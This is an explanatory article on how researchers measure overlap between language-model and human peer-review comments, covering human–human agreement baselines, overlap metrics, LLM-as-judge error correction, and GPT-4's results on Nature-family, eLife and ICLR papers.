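# Measured overlap between language-model and human reviewer comments

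## Peer-review comments and how much human reviewers repeat each other

Journals and conferences use peer review to help decide whether to publish a manuscript. An editor, or an area chair at a conference, sends it to a few experts in the field, who read it separately and each write a report. Since 2023, researchers have also asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write such reports. The quality of these reports is hard to measure directly because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with any given paper. A common substitute is to count how many of the model's criticisms a human reviewer of the same paper also made. Interpreting that count requires knowing how often two human reviewers make the same criticism, and they do so surprisingly rarely.

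### What a review contains

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 review form from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Each reviewer wrote a brief summary of the paper, a main review covering its originality, quality, clarity and significance, and remarks on its limitations and its effects on society. The reviewer then gave an overall rating from 1 ("Trivial or wrong") to 10 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. An area chair read all the reviews and wrote a meta-review with a recommendation. Forms vary between venues, but most reviews have a summary, strengths, criticisms and a recommendation.

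The criticisms are the part of a review that an author can act on. Studies usually count them as comments, each meaning one criticism of one aspect of a paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, call this a review item, and Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, calls it a critique claim, one problem that needs one fix. Kim and colleagues give two examples from a single review of a physical-sciences paper. The reviewer asks for a figure to include a comparison with an established simulation method, and also asks whether the authors would advise combining their technique with a more demanding family of quantum-chemistry calculations. The authors could satisfy the first and decline the second, so it makes sense to count them separately.

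Reviewers often separate their comments with bullet points, words like "First" and "Second", or paragraph breaks, and Kim's team used those marks to split reviews by hand. Across the 82 papers in their sample, human reviews had a mean of 8.8 comments and a median of 7, with a range from 1 to 72. *Reasons Reviewers Reject and Accept Manuscripts* (Bordage, 2001) found a similar average of 8.1 reasons per reviewer among those who recommended rejecting a manuscript. The top reason was inappropriate or incomplete statistics, followed by overinterpretation of the results. Text that was hard to follow and gaps in the literature review were also in the top ten.

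Some review comments matter much more than others. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, a content analysis of reviews, found that comments were split almost evenly between method (30.7%), theory (30.0%) and writing (29.2%), and most of the rest were approvals. Of the comments on method, 65.0% asked for more information, clarification or justification, and only 7.1% identified a problem with the method itself. In an overlap figure based on a simple count of shared comments, a request to describe the sampling procedure counts as much as the discovery that a proof fails.

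Kim and colleagues object to comparing only reviewers' recommendations, which are much easier to handle than their comments, because two reviews can reach the same recommendation while identifying entirely different problems. If one reviewer rejects a paper over its statistics and another over missing prior work, the author has two separate problems to fix, even though the recommendations match.

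### Where public reviews come from

Most journals and conferences keep their reviews confidential, so research on review comments relies on the few that publish them. The Nature portfolio, the family of journals around *Nature*, publishes reviewers' reports for accepted papers under a policy called transparent peer review, though many of its journals long left the choice to the authors. The other main source is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that runs its reviewing on a website called OpenReview, where anyone can read the reviews of accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also uses OpenReview, but in 2021 it released the reviews of accepted papers and kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors opted in.

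The best-known comparison of model and human comments, *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used 3,096 accepted papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 papers from ICLR.

A manuscript with a fault that no revision could repair should not reach the Nature collection. Two reviewers are likely to notice a glaring fault independently, so leaving such manuscripts out probably lowers the measured agreement between reviewers, though nobody can check this without the rejected ones. If authors also have a say in whether the reports appear, papers with embarrassing reviews may be missing too. ICLR has the full range of quality but covers only one field, and Kim and colleagues point out that most research on AI reviewers consists of AI researchers evaluating AI reviewers on AI papers.

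Accepted papers pose another problem because the published version has been revised. A model that reads it cannot find the faults the authors fixed in response to reviewers, so it will seem to miss them. Kim and colleagues avoided this by using only papers whose pre-review manuscript was public on Research Square, a preprint server. They also required public reviews and an expert in the right subfield, which left 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*.

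A comparison within one collection is still valid despite most of these problems, because the model and the humans review the same papers. Applying a percentage from one collection to another, or from accepted papers to all submissions, is much riskier.

### Two reviewers of one paper mostly raise different points

In "But the reviewers are making different criticisms of my paper!" (*American Psychologist*, 1990), Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg looked at the critical points in independent reviews of the same papers. Their central finding, according to *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?* (Armstrong and Hubbard, 1991), was that two reviews typically had no critical point in common.

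It would be unremarkable for two experts to share only three points out of eight, but these reviewers typically shared none. They did not necessarily contradict each other, since one who criticizes the statistics and another who criticizes the literature review may both be right.

Much larger samples now show a similar pattern. Gusev used a language model to extract the comments from public ICLR reviews and decide which of them stated the same problem. In 2020, before ChatGPT, the average review held 7.02 comments, and two reviews of the same paper shared an average of 0.48 comments. A third review added 6.16 comments that neither of the other two had made. Other methods give higher figures, though Kim and colleagues still found that a second human reviewer repeats only 25.8% of the first's comments. Part of the gap probably comes from how strictly each study decides that two comments make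 the same point.

### Agreement on verdicts

Reviewers agree more often about whether to accept a paper, at least before correcting for chance. The best evidence comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, split this group at random into two committees, and did not tell the committees that the paper had a duplicate. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited the 2014 experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the two experiments.

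| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if both committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| One committee's rejected papers that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figures assume that each committee accepts a paper with probability *p* regardless of its content, so the two disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of papers. The acceptance rate for the duplicated papers in 2021 was 22.7%, which gives 35.1%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. But they agreed on 77% of papers largely because both rejected most of what they read. Of the 679 papers with matching outcomes, 580 were rejections or withdrawals. A second committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers.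 These two experiments remain the field's benchmark. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which simulates pairs of committees from ICLR data for 2017 to 2025, checks its results against their disagreement rates of 25.9% and 23.0%.

The findings "half the accepted papers" and "no shared comment" don't by themselves show that verdicts are more reliable than comments, because chance produces far more agreement on verdicts. A verdict has two values, so two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would still agree about 65% of the time. A reviewer has a very large number of possible criticisms to choose from, so few would match by chance. The NeurIPS data also include an intermediate case, the flags that reviewers could raise to request an ethics review. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Random flagging at those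 rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 of a paper, so the reviewers were responding to something real, though they still missed most of what their counterparts had flagged.

### Unreliability or division of labour

One interpretation is that peer review is unreliable. A paper has a certain quality, reviewers measure it, and disagreement between them is measurement error. Cortes and Lawrence's model of review scores fits this view fairly well. In the model, a reviewer's score for a paper is *f* + *b* + *ε*, where *f* is the portion that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is that reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and *ε* is the reviewer's own opinion of this particular paper. When they fitted the model to about 6,000 scores from 2014, the variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *ε*. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation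 in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two committees, and the experiment produced 0.55.

*ε* may not really be error, since Cortes and Lawrence themselves suggest that it may reflect differing expertise or perspective. On this second reading, low agreement is a sign that the work has been divided sensibly. An editor who sends a clinical trial to a statistician and a cardiologist wants two different reports, and if the reports coincided, one of them would have been unnecessary. Gusev starts from this position, that peer review needs readers who find different problems. From the editor's side, Armstrong and Hubbard warn that prior research suggests requiring reviewers to agree would keep controversial findings out of print. Cortes and Lawrence also illustrate why consistency proves little, with the example of two committees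 that accept papers according to the number of references and so agree perfectly while making worthless decisions.

The 2021 chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers with split decisions, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the multiple-choice answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In other cases, the committees genuinely disagreed about how much the contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. In the rest, one committee had found a significant problem that the other had not, such as close prior work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method.

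That third group fits neither reading well. An incorrect proof is a real flaw in the paper, so the committee that found it was not producing noise. But the other committee, which normally had at least three reviewers, missed it, so the division of labour was not working very well either. A typical set of reviews probably covers only part of what is wrong with a paper. How large a part depends on how many of the unshared comments are correct and worth making, which overlap counts don't show, so someone has to judge the comments one by one.

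### Why a model needs a human–human baseline

Agreement with a human reviewer is therefore a weak standard for a language model. No human reviewer comes anywhere near 100% agreement with another, so a model's score should be compared with the human–human baseline, which is the overlap between two human reviewers of the same paper, measured in the same way. For the Nature-family journals, Liang and colleagues reported an overlap of 30.85% between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and a single human reviewer, and 28.58% between two human reviewers.

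A model that reaches the human–human baseline differs from a reviewer about as much as another reviewer would, but this doesn't show that the model is as useful. It could repeat the points that any competent reader would raise and miss the broken proof every time, and the comments that no human made could be nonsense or the best in the report. The baseline also has to come from the same papers as the model's figure, because human–human overlap varies between venues. Liang and colleagues measured 35.25% at ICLR, well above the figure for the Nature journals. The lists of comments also need to be of similar length, or the comparison has to correct for length, because a reviewer who writes more comments has more chances to match another reviewer's. Kim and colleagues told their AI reviewers to write at most five comments per paper, while one of the human reviewers in the same sample wrote 72.

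## How the overlap between two reviews is calculated

Reviews are written as prose, so measuring their overlap first requires deciding where each comment begins and ends, and which comments in different reviews make the same point. Doing this by hand for thousands of papers would take too long, so Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 for both steps. GPT-4 had also written the reviews being tested. Several later studies build on their procedure.

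### Extraction and matching

First, GPT-4 extracts the criticisms from one review, written by a human or a model, into a numbered list that leaves out praise. Each entry has a short summary and the reviewer's own words.

In the second step, GPT-4 receives two such lists for the same paper and returns the pairs of comments it labels as matching, with a reason for each. In early trials it matched comments too loosely, so the researchers also had it grade the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10. They counted only pairs graded 7 or above, because grades of 5 and 6 did not always agree with human judgement.

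| Grade | Meaning | Counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Similar themes, different angles | No |
| 6 | A common theme, but different perspectives or suggestions | No |
| 7 | Largely the same point, with some different details | Yes |
| 8 | Similar concerns, slight differences | Yes |
| 9 | Nearly the same, apart from wording | Yes |
| 10 | The same concern | Yes |

The instructions to GPT-4 describe a match as two "nearly identical" points, but points graded 7 can be less alike than that. The journal version by Liang and colleagues gives an example from a paper on the "modality gap", a separation between the ways some models represent images and text. GPT-4's review includes the criticism that the paper offers no method for closing the gap. One of the human reviewer's comments is also about the gap, and GPT-4 grades the pair 7. Its explanation starts with what the two comments share and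 then contrasts them. One revision may not satisfy both reviewers when their comments match at this grade.

### Checking GPT-4 against human judgement

Two co-authors checked the lists of comments extracted from 639 reviews, 489 by humans and 150 by GPT-4. They found 2,634 correctly extracted comments, 110 that GPT-4 had missed and 63 that it had wrongly extracted or split. Precision, the share of extracted comments that were correct, was 0.977. Recall, the share of actual comments that were correctly extracted, was 0.960. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.968.

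GPT-4 was less accurate at matching comments. The researchers sampled 760 pairs of reviews, of which 332 paired a GPT-4 review with a human review and 428 paired two human reviews. They paired every comment in one review with every comment in the other, which gave 12,035 pairs of comments. Three co-authors, who did not see GPT-4's answers, decided which pairs matched.

| | GPT-4: match | GPT-4: no match |
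|---|---|---|
| Humans: match | 685 | 95 |
| Humans: no match | 197 | 11,058 |

GPT-4 matched comments with a precision of 0.777, a recall of 0.878 and an F1 of 0.824. It was right on 97.6% of the pairs, but that figure overstates how well it finds matches. Nearly all pairs of comments are about different things, so a matcher that never found a match would have been right on 93.5%.

People don't always agree on matches either. Three annotators each judged 800 of the pairs, and any two of them agreed 89.8% of the time. GPT-4 had called half of these pairs matches, so the sample had many more borderline pairs than the full set, and two annotators would have agreed on roughly half of it by chance. The annotators' F1 against the majority view was 88.7%, not far above GPT-4's 82.4%, although the samples differ and each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. People would probably also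 disagree about some of the pairs that GPT-4 appears to get wrong.

### From matches to percentages

Suppose a model makes 6 comments on a paper, a human reviewer makes 9, and 2 of the model's comments match 2 of the human's. Researchers have at least six ways to turn these counts into a percentage. In the table, *m* is the number of model comments, *n* the number of human comments and *k* the number of matches. The last column gives each measure's highest possible value for these two lists, reached when every model comment matches a different human comment.

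| Measure | Formula | With 2 matches | With 6 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | *k* / *m* | 33% | 100% |
| Coverage | *k* / *n* | 22% | 67% |
| Overlap coefficient | *k* / min(*m*, *n*) | 33% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | *k* / (*m* + *n* − *k*) | 15% | 67% |
| Dice coefficient | 2*k* / (*m* + *n*) | 27% | 80% |
| Share of matching pairs | *k* / (*m* × *n*) | 3.7% | 11% |

Liang and colleagues mainly use the hit rate, which is the share of one review's comments that also appear in the other review. The result depends on which review's comments are the denominator. The figures of 30.85% and 28.58% for the Nature-family journals are hit rates. Coverage divides the same matches by the number of comments in the human review. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, calls these two measures precision and recall, terms that treat the human review as correct and complete.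 By that standard, an unmatched comment looks like a mistake, and so would most of a second human reviewer's comments.

The overlap coefficient, which Gusev uses to compare reviews that venues received, divides the number of shared points by the length of the shorter list. The Jaccard index divides it by the number of distinct points in the two reviews together, which is 6 + 9 − 2 = 13 in the example. The Dice coefficient divides it by the average length of the two lists. For a single pair of reviews, the Dice coefficient equals 2*J* / (1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard index, so it gives the same information.

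Liang and colleagues calculated the hit rate, the overlap coefficient, the Jaccard index and the Dice coefficient, and GPT-4 was comparable to a human reviewer on all four. Their result therefore doesn't depend on the choice of denominator. It could still depend on the matcher, since any errors in its matches affect all four measures.

Some studies also compare a model with all of a paper's reviewers at once. If a second human reviewer in the example matched one more of the model's comments, the model's hit rate against the pooled reviews would be 3 out of 6, or 50%, even though its comments were the same. Pooled figures rise with the number of reviewers, so they are not comparable with figures for a single reviewer.

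The formulas also require comments to match one to one, which they don't always do. Suppose one of the model's comments is that the paper needs comparisons with more methods, and the human names two missing methods in separate comments. The model's comment then matches both human comments, which adds 1 out of 6 to the hit rate but 2 out of 9 to coverage.

### Why the same reviews can give 3% and a quarter

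The last measure in the table, the share of possible comment pairs that match, causes the most confusion. In the example, the two matches are 22% of the human's comments but only 3.7% of the 54 possible pairs. For pairs of human reviewers, Kim and colleagues report that 3.4% of the comment pairs match and that one reviewer's comments cover 25.8% of another's.

These figures are consistent with each other because the share of matching pairs falls as reviews get longer, even if the reviewers agree just as much. The matcher compares each comment in one review with every comment in the other, but each comment can normally match at most one or two of them. Two identical reviews of nine comments each would match on only 9 of 81 pairs, or 11%, if each comment matched only its copy.

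Multiplying the share of matching pairs by the number of comments in the other list gives the hit rate. In the example, 3.7% times 9 is 33%. Human reviews in Kim's sample average 8.8 comments, and 3.4% times 8.8 is about 30%, reasonably close to the coverage of 25.8%. The two figures differ, probably because some comments match more than one other and because papers with very long reviews supply a large part of the pairs.

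How finely a study divides the reviews matters for the same reason. Liang and colleagues' extraction produced 2,697 comments from the 639 reviews in their check, or about 4.2 per review. Kim and colleagues divided their human reviews by hand and got about twice as many per review. The samples differ, since the 639 include GPT-4's reviews, but GPT-4 may also have grouped related complaints together during extraction. Broader comments match more easily. If the two reviews in the example were divided into 4 and 5 broader comments instead of 6 and 9, and the two matches remained, the hit rate would rise from 33% to 50% and coverage from 22% to 40%.

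In Liang and colleagues' check, human annotators found matches in 6.5% of the comment pairs, almost twice the share that Kim and colleagues report for human reviewers. But multiplying 6.5% by 4.2 comments gives a hit rate of about 27%, so by this rough calculation most of the difference comes from the length of the lists.

### Controlling for length

Longer reviews have an advantage on coverage but not the same advantage on hit rate, because every extra comment also adds to the denominator. If all of a reviewer's comments had the same chance of matching, the expected hit rate would be the same for the first six comments as for all nine.

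Liang and colleagues split each human review of the Nature-family papers into quarters and found that GPT-4 matched 21.23% of the comments in the first quarter and 16.74% in the second, with lower rates after that. They suggest that reviewers put their most important concerns first. A long review is therefore likely to have a lower hit rate than a short one by the same person, because it includes more of the less important concerns.

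To make the comparison fairer, Liang and colleagues cut the first human's list to its first *N* comments, where *N* is the number GPT-4 made on the same paper. They then counted how many of those *N* the second human had also made. This probably raises the human–human baseline. For example, if one human reviewer makes 9 comments, another human repeats 2 of them, and GPT-4 makes 6 comments, the hit rate without the cut is 2 out of 9, or 22%. If both repeated comments are among the first 6, the cut raises it to 2 out of 6, or 33%.

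The control cuts long human reviews to their first comments but keeps GPT-4's whole list, including any weak comments at the end. If other humans also repeat early comments more often, as GPT-4 does, this biases the comparison against GPT-4 and can't explain why GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the human reviewers. This is likely, but the quarter-by-quarter figures don't test whether humans do so. The effect seems small in any case, since Liang and colleagues got largely similar results with and without the control. Reviews have only about four comments each, so there is often little to cut.

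*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) measures how many of the weaknesses listed by a paper's human reviewers another review also identifies. To control for length without relying on the order of comments, it averages this coverage over every possible selection of *K* weaknesses from the review being scored, where *K* is the average number of weaknesses that each human reviewer listed for that paper. Each human reviewer is scored the same way, against a pool that excludes their own review.

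This average is simple to calculate if each covered human weakness corresponds to one model comment. A model that lists 12 weaknesses and covers 4 of 9 human ones has a raw coverage of 44%. With *K* = 6, each of its comments appears in half of the selections, so the adjusted coverage is 22%. Putting the best comments first doesn't raise the adjusted coverage, although it would matter to an author who reads only the top of the list.

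### Correcting for matcher errors

In Liang and colleagues' check, GPT-4 found 882 matches and the human annotators found 780. GPT-4 missed 95 real matches and added 197 false ones, so its total was 13% too high. Because missed and false matches partly cancel out in a total, a matcher can be unreliable on individual pairs and still produce a fairly accurate overlap percentage.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The standard solution is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' work. The correction requires the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of true cases that the test detects, which for a matcher is the same as recall. Specificity (*Sp*) is the share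 of non-cases that it rejects.

If the true share of matches is *π*, the matcher reports a share *p* made up of the real matches it finds and the non-matches it gets wrong:

*p* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *π*)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows that solving this for *π* gives the correction:

*π* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For GPT-4 as a matcher, *Se* is 685 / 780 = 0.878 and *Sp* is 11,058 / 11,255 = 0.9825. It classified 882 of the 12,035 pairs as matches, so *p* is 7.33%. The corrected share is 0.0558 / 0.8607, or 6.48%. This equals the share that the annotators found (780 of 12,035) because the error rates come from the same pairs. The correction is useful when researchers apply those rates to pairs that nobody has labelled.

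Neither the preprint's description of its methods nor the main text of the journal article mentions such a correction, so the published hit rates of 30.85% and 28.58% appear to be the matcher's uncorrected output.

Correcting a hit rate for the matcher's errors takes care, because the error rates describe pairs of comments and a hit rate describes single comments. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that looks for faults in the work of transaction agents, warns against mixing the two levels. Putting 30.85% straight into the formula raises it to 33.8%, even though GPT-4 declares too many matches and the correction should lower it. Used this way, the formula takes 1.75% as the chance that a comment with no real match gets a false one. That is the rate for a single pair, and the matcher compares each comment with about four others, so the chance of at least one false match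 is nearly 7% if its errors are independent.

A cruder method scales the hit rates down by the overall excess, multiplying them by 780 / 882. This gives about 27.3% for GPT-4 against a human and 25.3% for two humans. The true reduction is probably somewhat smaller, because a false match doesn't raise the hit rate if the comment already has a real match. These estimates are close to the 28% and 25% that Liang and colleagues later obtained when human annotators assessed the reviews of 400 papers themselves.

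Scaling both figures by the same factor leaves the comparison between them almost unchanged. But using the same factor assumes that GPT-4 makes errors at the same rate on both kinds of pairs, and the published table of errors combines the two kinds. GPT-4's lead over the human reviewers is 2.3 percentage points. With about four comments per review, only around half a percentage point more false matches per pair would create a lead of that size. The opposite difference in error rates could equally hide a lead.

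### When one model writes, extracts and matches

Error rates may be unequal because GPT-4 wrote the model reviews, extracted the comments from all the reviews and decided which ones matched. Kim and colleagues also point out that Liang's team used GPT-4 as the matcher. GPT-4 might match comments more readily when they are phrased the way it writes. When extracting comments, it may also summarise a human's specific complaint as a more general one that resembles what it tends to write. Liang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the original wording next to each summary and telling GPT-4 to examine that wording closely.

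The best way to defend the use of a language-model judge is to compare its judgments with human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) did this for a language model that checked whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. It reports the judge's errors against human labels, both overall and for each model that produced recommendations. The judge came from the same company as one of the four recommenders, and its net error was almost identical for that recommender (−0.041) and the other three (−0.039).

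Liang and colleagues could produce a similar breakdown, since their labelled sample includes 332 pairings of GPT-4 with a human and 428 pairings of two humans. Separate error tables for the two kinds of pairing would show directly whether GPT-4 favours its own comments. Without them, the best available evidence is the check on 400 papers, in which GPT-4 still came out slightly ahead when people did the assessing. This suggests that any favouritism was too small to explain the result.

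### Separating target, criticism and evidence

All of this assumes that people know what "the same point" means, which a similarity scale leaves rather vague. Kim and colleagues divide each comment into three components. The target is the part of the paper the comment is about, such as a figure, an equation or a claim. The criticism is what the reviewer thinks is wrong with it. The evidence is whatever the reviewer offers in support, such as a quotation from the paper or a reference to other work.

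Two reviewers who both complain about Figure 2 have the same target. If one says it lacks error bars and the other says its colours are hard to distinguish, their criticisms differ. If both say that it lacks error bars but cite different sentences from the methods section, only their evidence differs. Any pair of comments therefore belongs to one of four categories:

1. Different targets.
2. The same target but different criticisms.
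3. The same target and criticism, but different evidence.
4. The same target, criticism and evidence.

Categories 3 and 4 count as matches. Kim and colleagues based this rule on how the scientists in their study treated overlap when they noted which comments were unique to one reviewer. It is close to Liang's cut-off, under which a pair with a common theme but different suggestions would get a grade of 6 and be left out. Its advantage is that readers can see how the threshold affects the result. If a shared target were enough for a match, the coverage of one human reviewer by another would rise from 25.8% to 43.8%.

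The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* describes another rule, which requires a match to be specific as well as closely related. Two comments that only ask for more experiments would not match under this rule, but they could under Kim and colleagues' scheme if both concern the same part of the paper.

Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs to classify, so they also used a language model. They tested eight candidates on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. Two were embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. These separated matches from non-matches with 77.4% and 80.5% accuracy. The other six were language models, which scored between 89.0% and 92.7%. Liang's matcher was given only the two lists of comments, but these six models could also use the paper. The team chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 92.7% and picked the exact category for 83.5%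 of the pairs. None of the reviews tested came from GPT-5.4, although one set came from an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (a specificity of 96.8%). Kim and colleagues used these values to correct their results with the Rogan–Gladen method, and they published both the raw and corrected shares of matching pairs. For two human reviewers, the correction lowers the share from 6.0% to 3.4%.

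That is a large change to base on three false matches. With four false matches among the 94 pairs, the corrected share would have been about 2.1%, and with two it would have been about 4.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is small. Here the denominator is 0.84, which is large enough, but the result is still sensitive to small changes in the number of false matches because real matches are so rare that false ones make up about half of what the matcher reports. The problem was more extreme in the catalogue study, where specificity was estimated from three labels and three of four corrected rates fell below zero. Kim and colleagues include this uncertainty in their 95% confidence interval for the share of matching human–human pairs, which runs from 0.0% to 7.7%.

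The labelled pairs also differ from the pairs being corrected, which come from two human reviewers. Of the 164 labelled pairs, 85 compare two AI reviews and 79 compare an AI review with a human one. Kim and colleagues call it plausible but untested that the same error rates apply to human pairs. They may not, because 27 of the 94 labelled non-matches (29%) share a target, which makes them easy to mistake for matches, while only about 9% of non-matching human pairs do. If all three false matches came from those 27 pairs, the matcher would make far fewer false matches on human pairs than the correction assumes, and the corrected share would be nearly 6% instead of 3.4%.

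## GPT-4 compared with reviewers at Nature-family journals, eLife and ICLR

Liang and colleagues posted their comparison as a preprint in October 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The version that *NEJM AI* published in July 2024 added two sets of biomedical papers but used the same model. The results come from one 2023 model given one set of instructions, so they are a poor guide to later models.

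### The papers and their reviews

The Nature-family sample has 3,096 papers published between January 2022 and mid-June 2023, with 8,745 reviews, or about 2.8 per paper. Liang and colleagues call these 8,745 "comments" in the main text, but each is a whole review. The papers come from 15 journals, but just over half are from *Nature Communications* (810) and *Nature* (773), while four of the journals supply fewer than 70 each. Only about 46% of *Nature* authors chose to publish their reviews as of 2021, so the sample probably misses around half of the papers that *Nature* published.

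The ICLR sample has 1,709 papers from the 2022 and 2023 conferences, with 6,506 reviews, or about 3.8 per paper. Liang and colleagues sampled separately from each outcome, taking 145 oral presentations, 373 spotlights, 397 posters, 425 rejections and 369 papers withdrawn after the reviews came out. ICLR reserves oral presentations for roughly the top 5% of accepted papers, but they make up 16% of the accepted papers here. Overlap was lower for stronger papers, so the average across all ICLR submissions is probably higher than in this sample.

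For the journal version, the team added 1,632 reviews of 666 randomly sampled submissions to eLife, an open-access life sciences journal. They also separately analysed 425 health sciences papers from the Nature portfolio.

GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and the researchers used papers from 2022 onwards so that the model could not have seen the reviews. Some of the papers may have been online as preprints before the cutoff, but this matters less because the journals publish the reviews only when the final article appears.

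### What GPT-4 read and wrote

A program extracted the text from each paper's PDF. GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, including its own answer, so the researchers gave it only the first 6,500. These contained the title, the abstract, the figure and table captions, and as much of the main text as would fit. The average ICLR paper has 5,841 tokens and fits completely. The average Nature-family paper has 12,444, so GPT-4 read only about half of it. Many Nature-family journals print the methods after the discussion, so the cut probably removed the methods from many papers. GPT-4 also couldn't see any figures, while the human reviewers had the complete manuscript.

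GPT-4 was instructed to write a peer review in outline form, with four parts: the work's novelty and importance, reasons to accept the paper, reasons to reject it, and suggestions for improvement.

GPT-4 had to support each reason for rejection with at least two further points and be as specific and detailed as possible. It wrote the whole review in one pass, without a chance to check or revise it, and the researchers had not trained it on examples of good reviews.

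The reasons for rejecting a paper and the suggestions for improving it tend to repeat each other. In the review of the "modality gap" paper, for example, the first reason for rejection is that the paper has no method for closing the gap, and the first suggestion is to investigate ways of closing it. *MARG* (2024), which proposes a rival system for writing reviews with GPT-4, explains that the extraction step merges such repeats. When its developers ran Liang's procedure on their own set of papers, they were left with an average of 4.0 criticisms per review.

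### Hit rates against individual reviewers

| Papers | Number | GPT-4 and one human | Two humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature family | 3,096 | 30.85% | 28.58% | 2.27 points |
| ICLR | 1,709 | 39.23% | 35.25% | 3.98 points |
| eLife | 666 | 32.07% | 30.58% | 1.49 points |
| Health sciences (Nature portfolio) | 425 | 31.48% | 27.91% | 3.57 points |

These are hit rates, so the first row means that an individual reviewer had also made 30.85% of GPT-4's comments. GPT-4's rate is slightly higher in all four rows, and Liang and colleagues call the two columns comparable. The health-science papers appear to be part of the Nature-family sample. If so, the last row repeats some of the same data and shouldn't count as a fourth confirmation.

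GPT-4's hit rate varied widely across the Nature-family journals. It was 39.16% for *Nature* and 15.58% for *Communications Materials*. A quarter of the papers came from *Nature*, which raises the Nature-family average considerably. If that average weights every paper equally, the hit rate for the other 14 journals combined is only about 28%.

GPT-4 repeated human reviewers' comments more at journals where the reviewers repeated each other more, with a correlation of 0.80 across the 15 journals. Liang and colleagues take this as further evidence that GPT-4's feedback resembles a reviewer's. The evidence is fairly weak, because the correlation would be just as high if GPT-4's overlap were ten points below the humans' at every journal. The correlation does suggest that overlap depends heavily on the venue, perhaps because some fields have more standard criticisms or some journals choose reviewers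 with more similar expertise.

The gap between ICLR and the Nature family also seems to come from the venues. Pairs of human reviewers, who had the full text, agreed less on Nature-family papers than on ICLR papers, by nearly seven percentage points, so the gap probably isn't just a result of GPT-4 having read only half the text of Nature-family papers. Longer human reviews can't explain ICLR's higher figures either. A longer review gives each of GPT-4's comments more chances to match, but the average Nature-family review (1,338 tokens) is about twice as long as the average ICLR review (672 tokens).

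### Matches with at least one reviewer

GPT-4's comments matched a comment from at least one of the paper's reviewers 57.55% of the time for Nature-family papers and 77.18% of the time for ICLR papers. These pooled figures are much higher than those in the table because each GPT-4 comment can match any of several reviewers' comments.

If each GPT-4 comment had an independent 30.85% chance of matching each reviewer, about 65% of comments would match at least one reviewer of an average Nature-family paper, which has 2.8 reviewers. The same calculation gives about 85% for ICLR, which has 3.8 reviewers per paper. The real figures are seven or eight percentage points lower, mainly because matches cluster on points that several reviewers made, while other comments match no reviewer.

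ICLR's larger number of reviewers therefore accounts for part of its lead on this measure. Liang and colleagues don't give an equivalent figure for humans, and a fair one would have to allow for a human reviewer having one fewer colleague to match. Without that figure, it is unclear whether a human reviewer would have done better than GPT-4's 57.55%.

### Accepted and rejected papers at ICLR

The ICLR papers allow a comparison that the Nature-family papers don't, since they include rejections.

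| Outcome | GPT-4 and one human | Two humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral presentation | 30.63% | 23.54% | 7.09 points |
| Spotlight | 32.12% | 24.52% | 7.60 points |
| Rejected | 47.09% | 43.80% | 3.29 points |

In the preprint's abstract, Liang and colleagues give 43.80% as GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers on rejected papers. In the preprint's text, 43.80% is the overlap between two humans, and GPT-4's figure is 47.09%. The journal article repeats the figures from the text and leaves the number out of its abstract. The lead author's Stanford dissertation, Liang (2025), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, also gives 47.09% for GPT-4, so the preprint's abstract almost certainly contains an error. The error has spread to a news article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Researchers Use GPT-4 To Generate Feedback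 on Scientific Manuscripts* (2023), which gives the overlap on rejected papers as "almost 44 percent."

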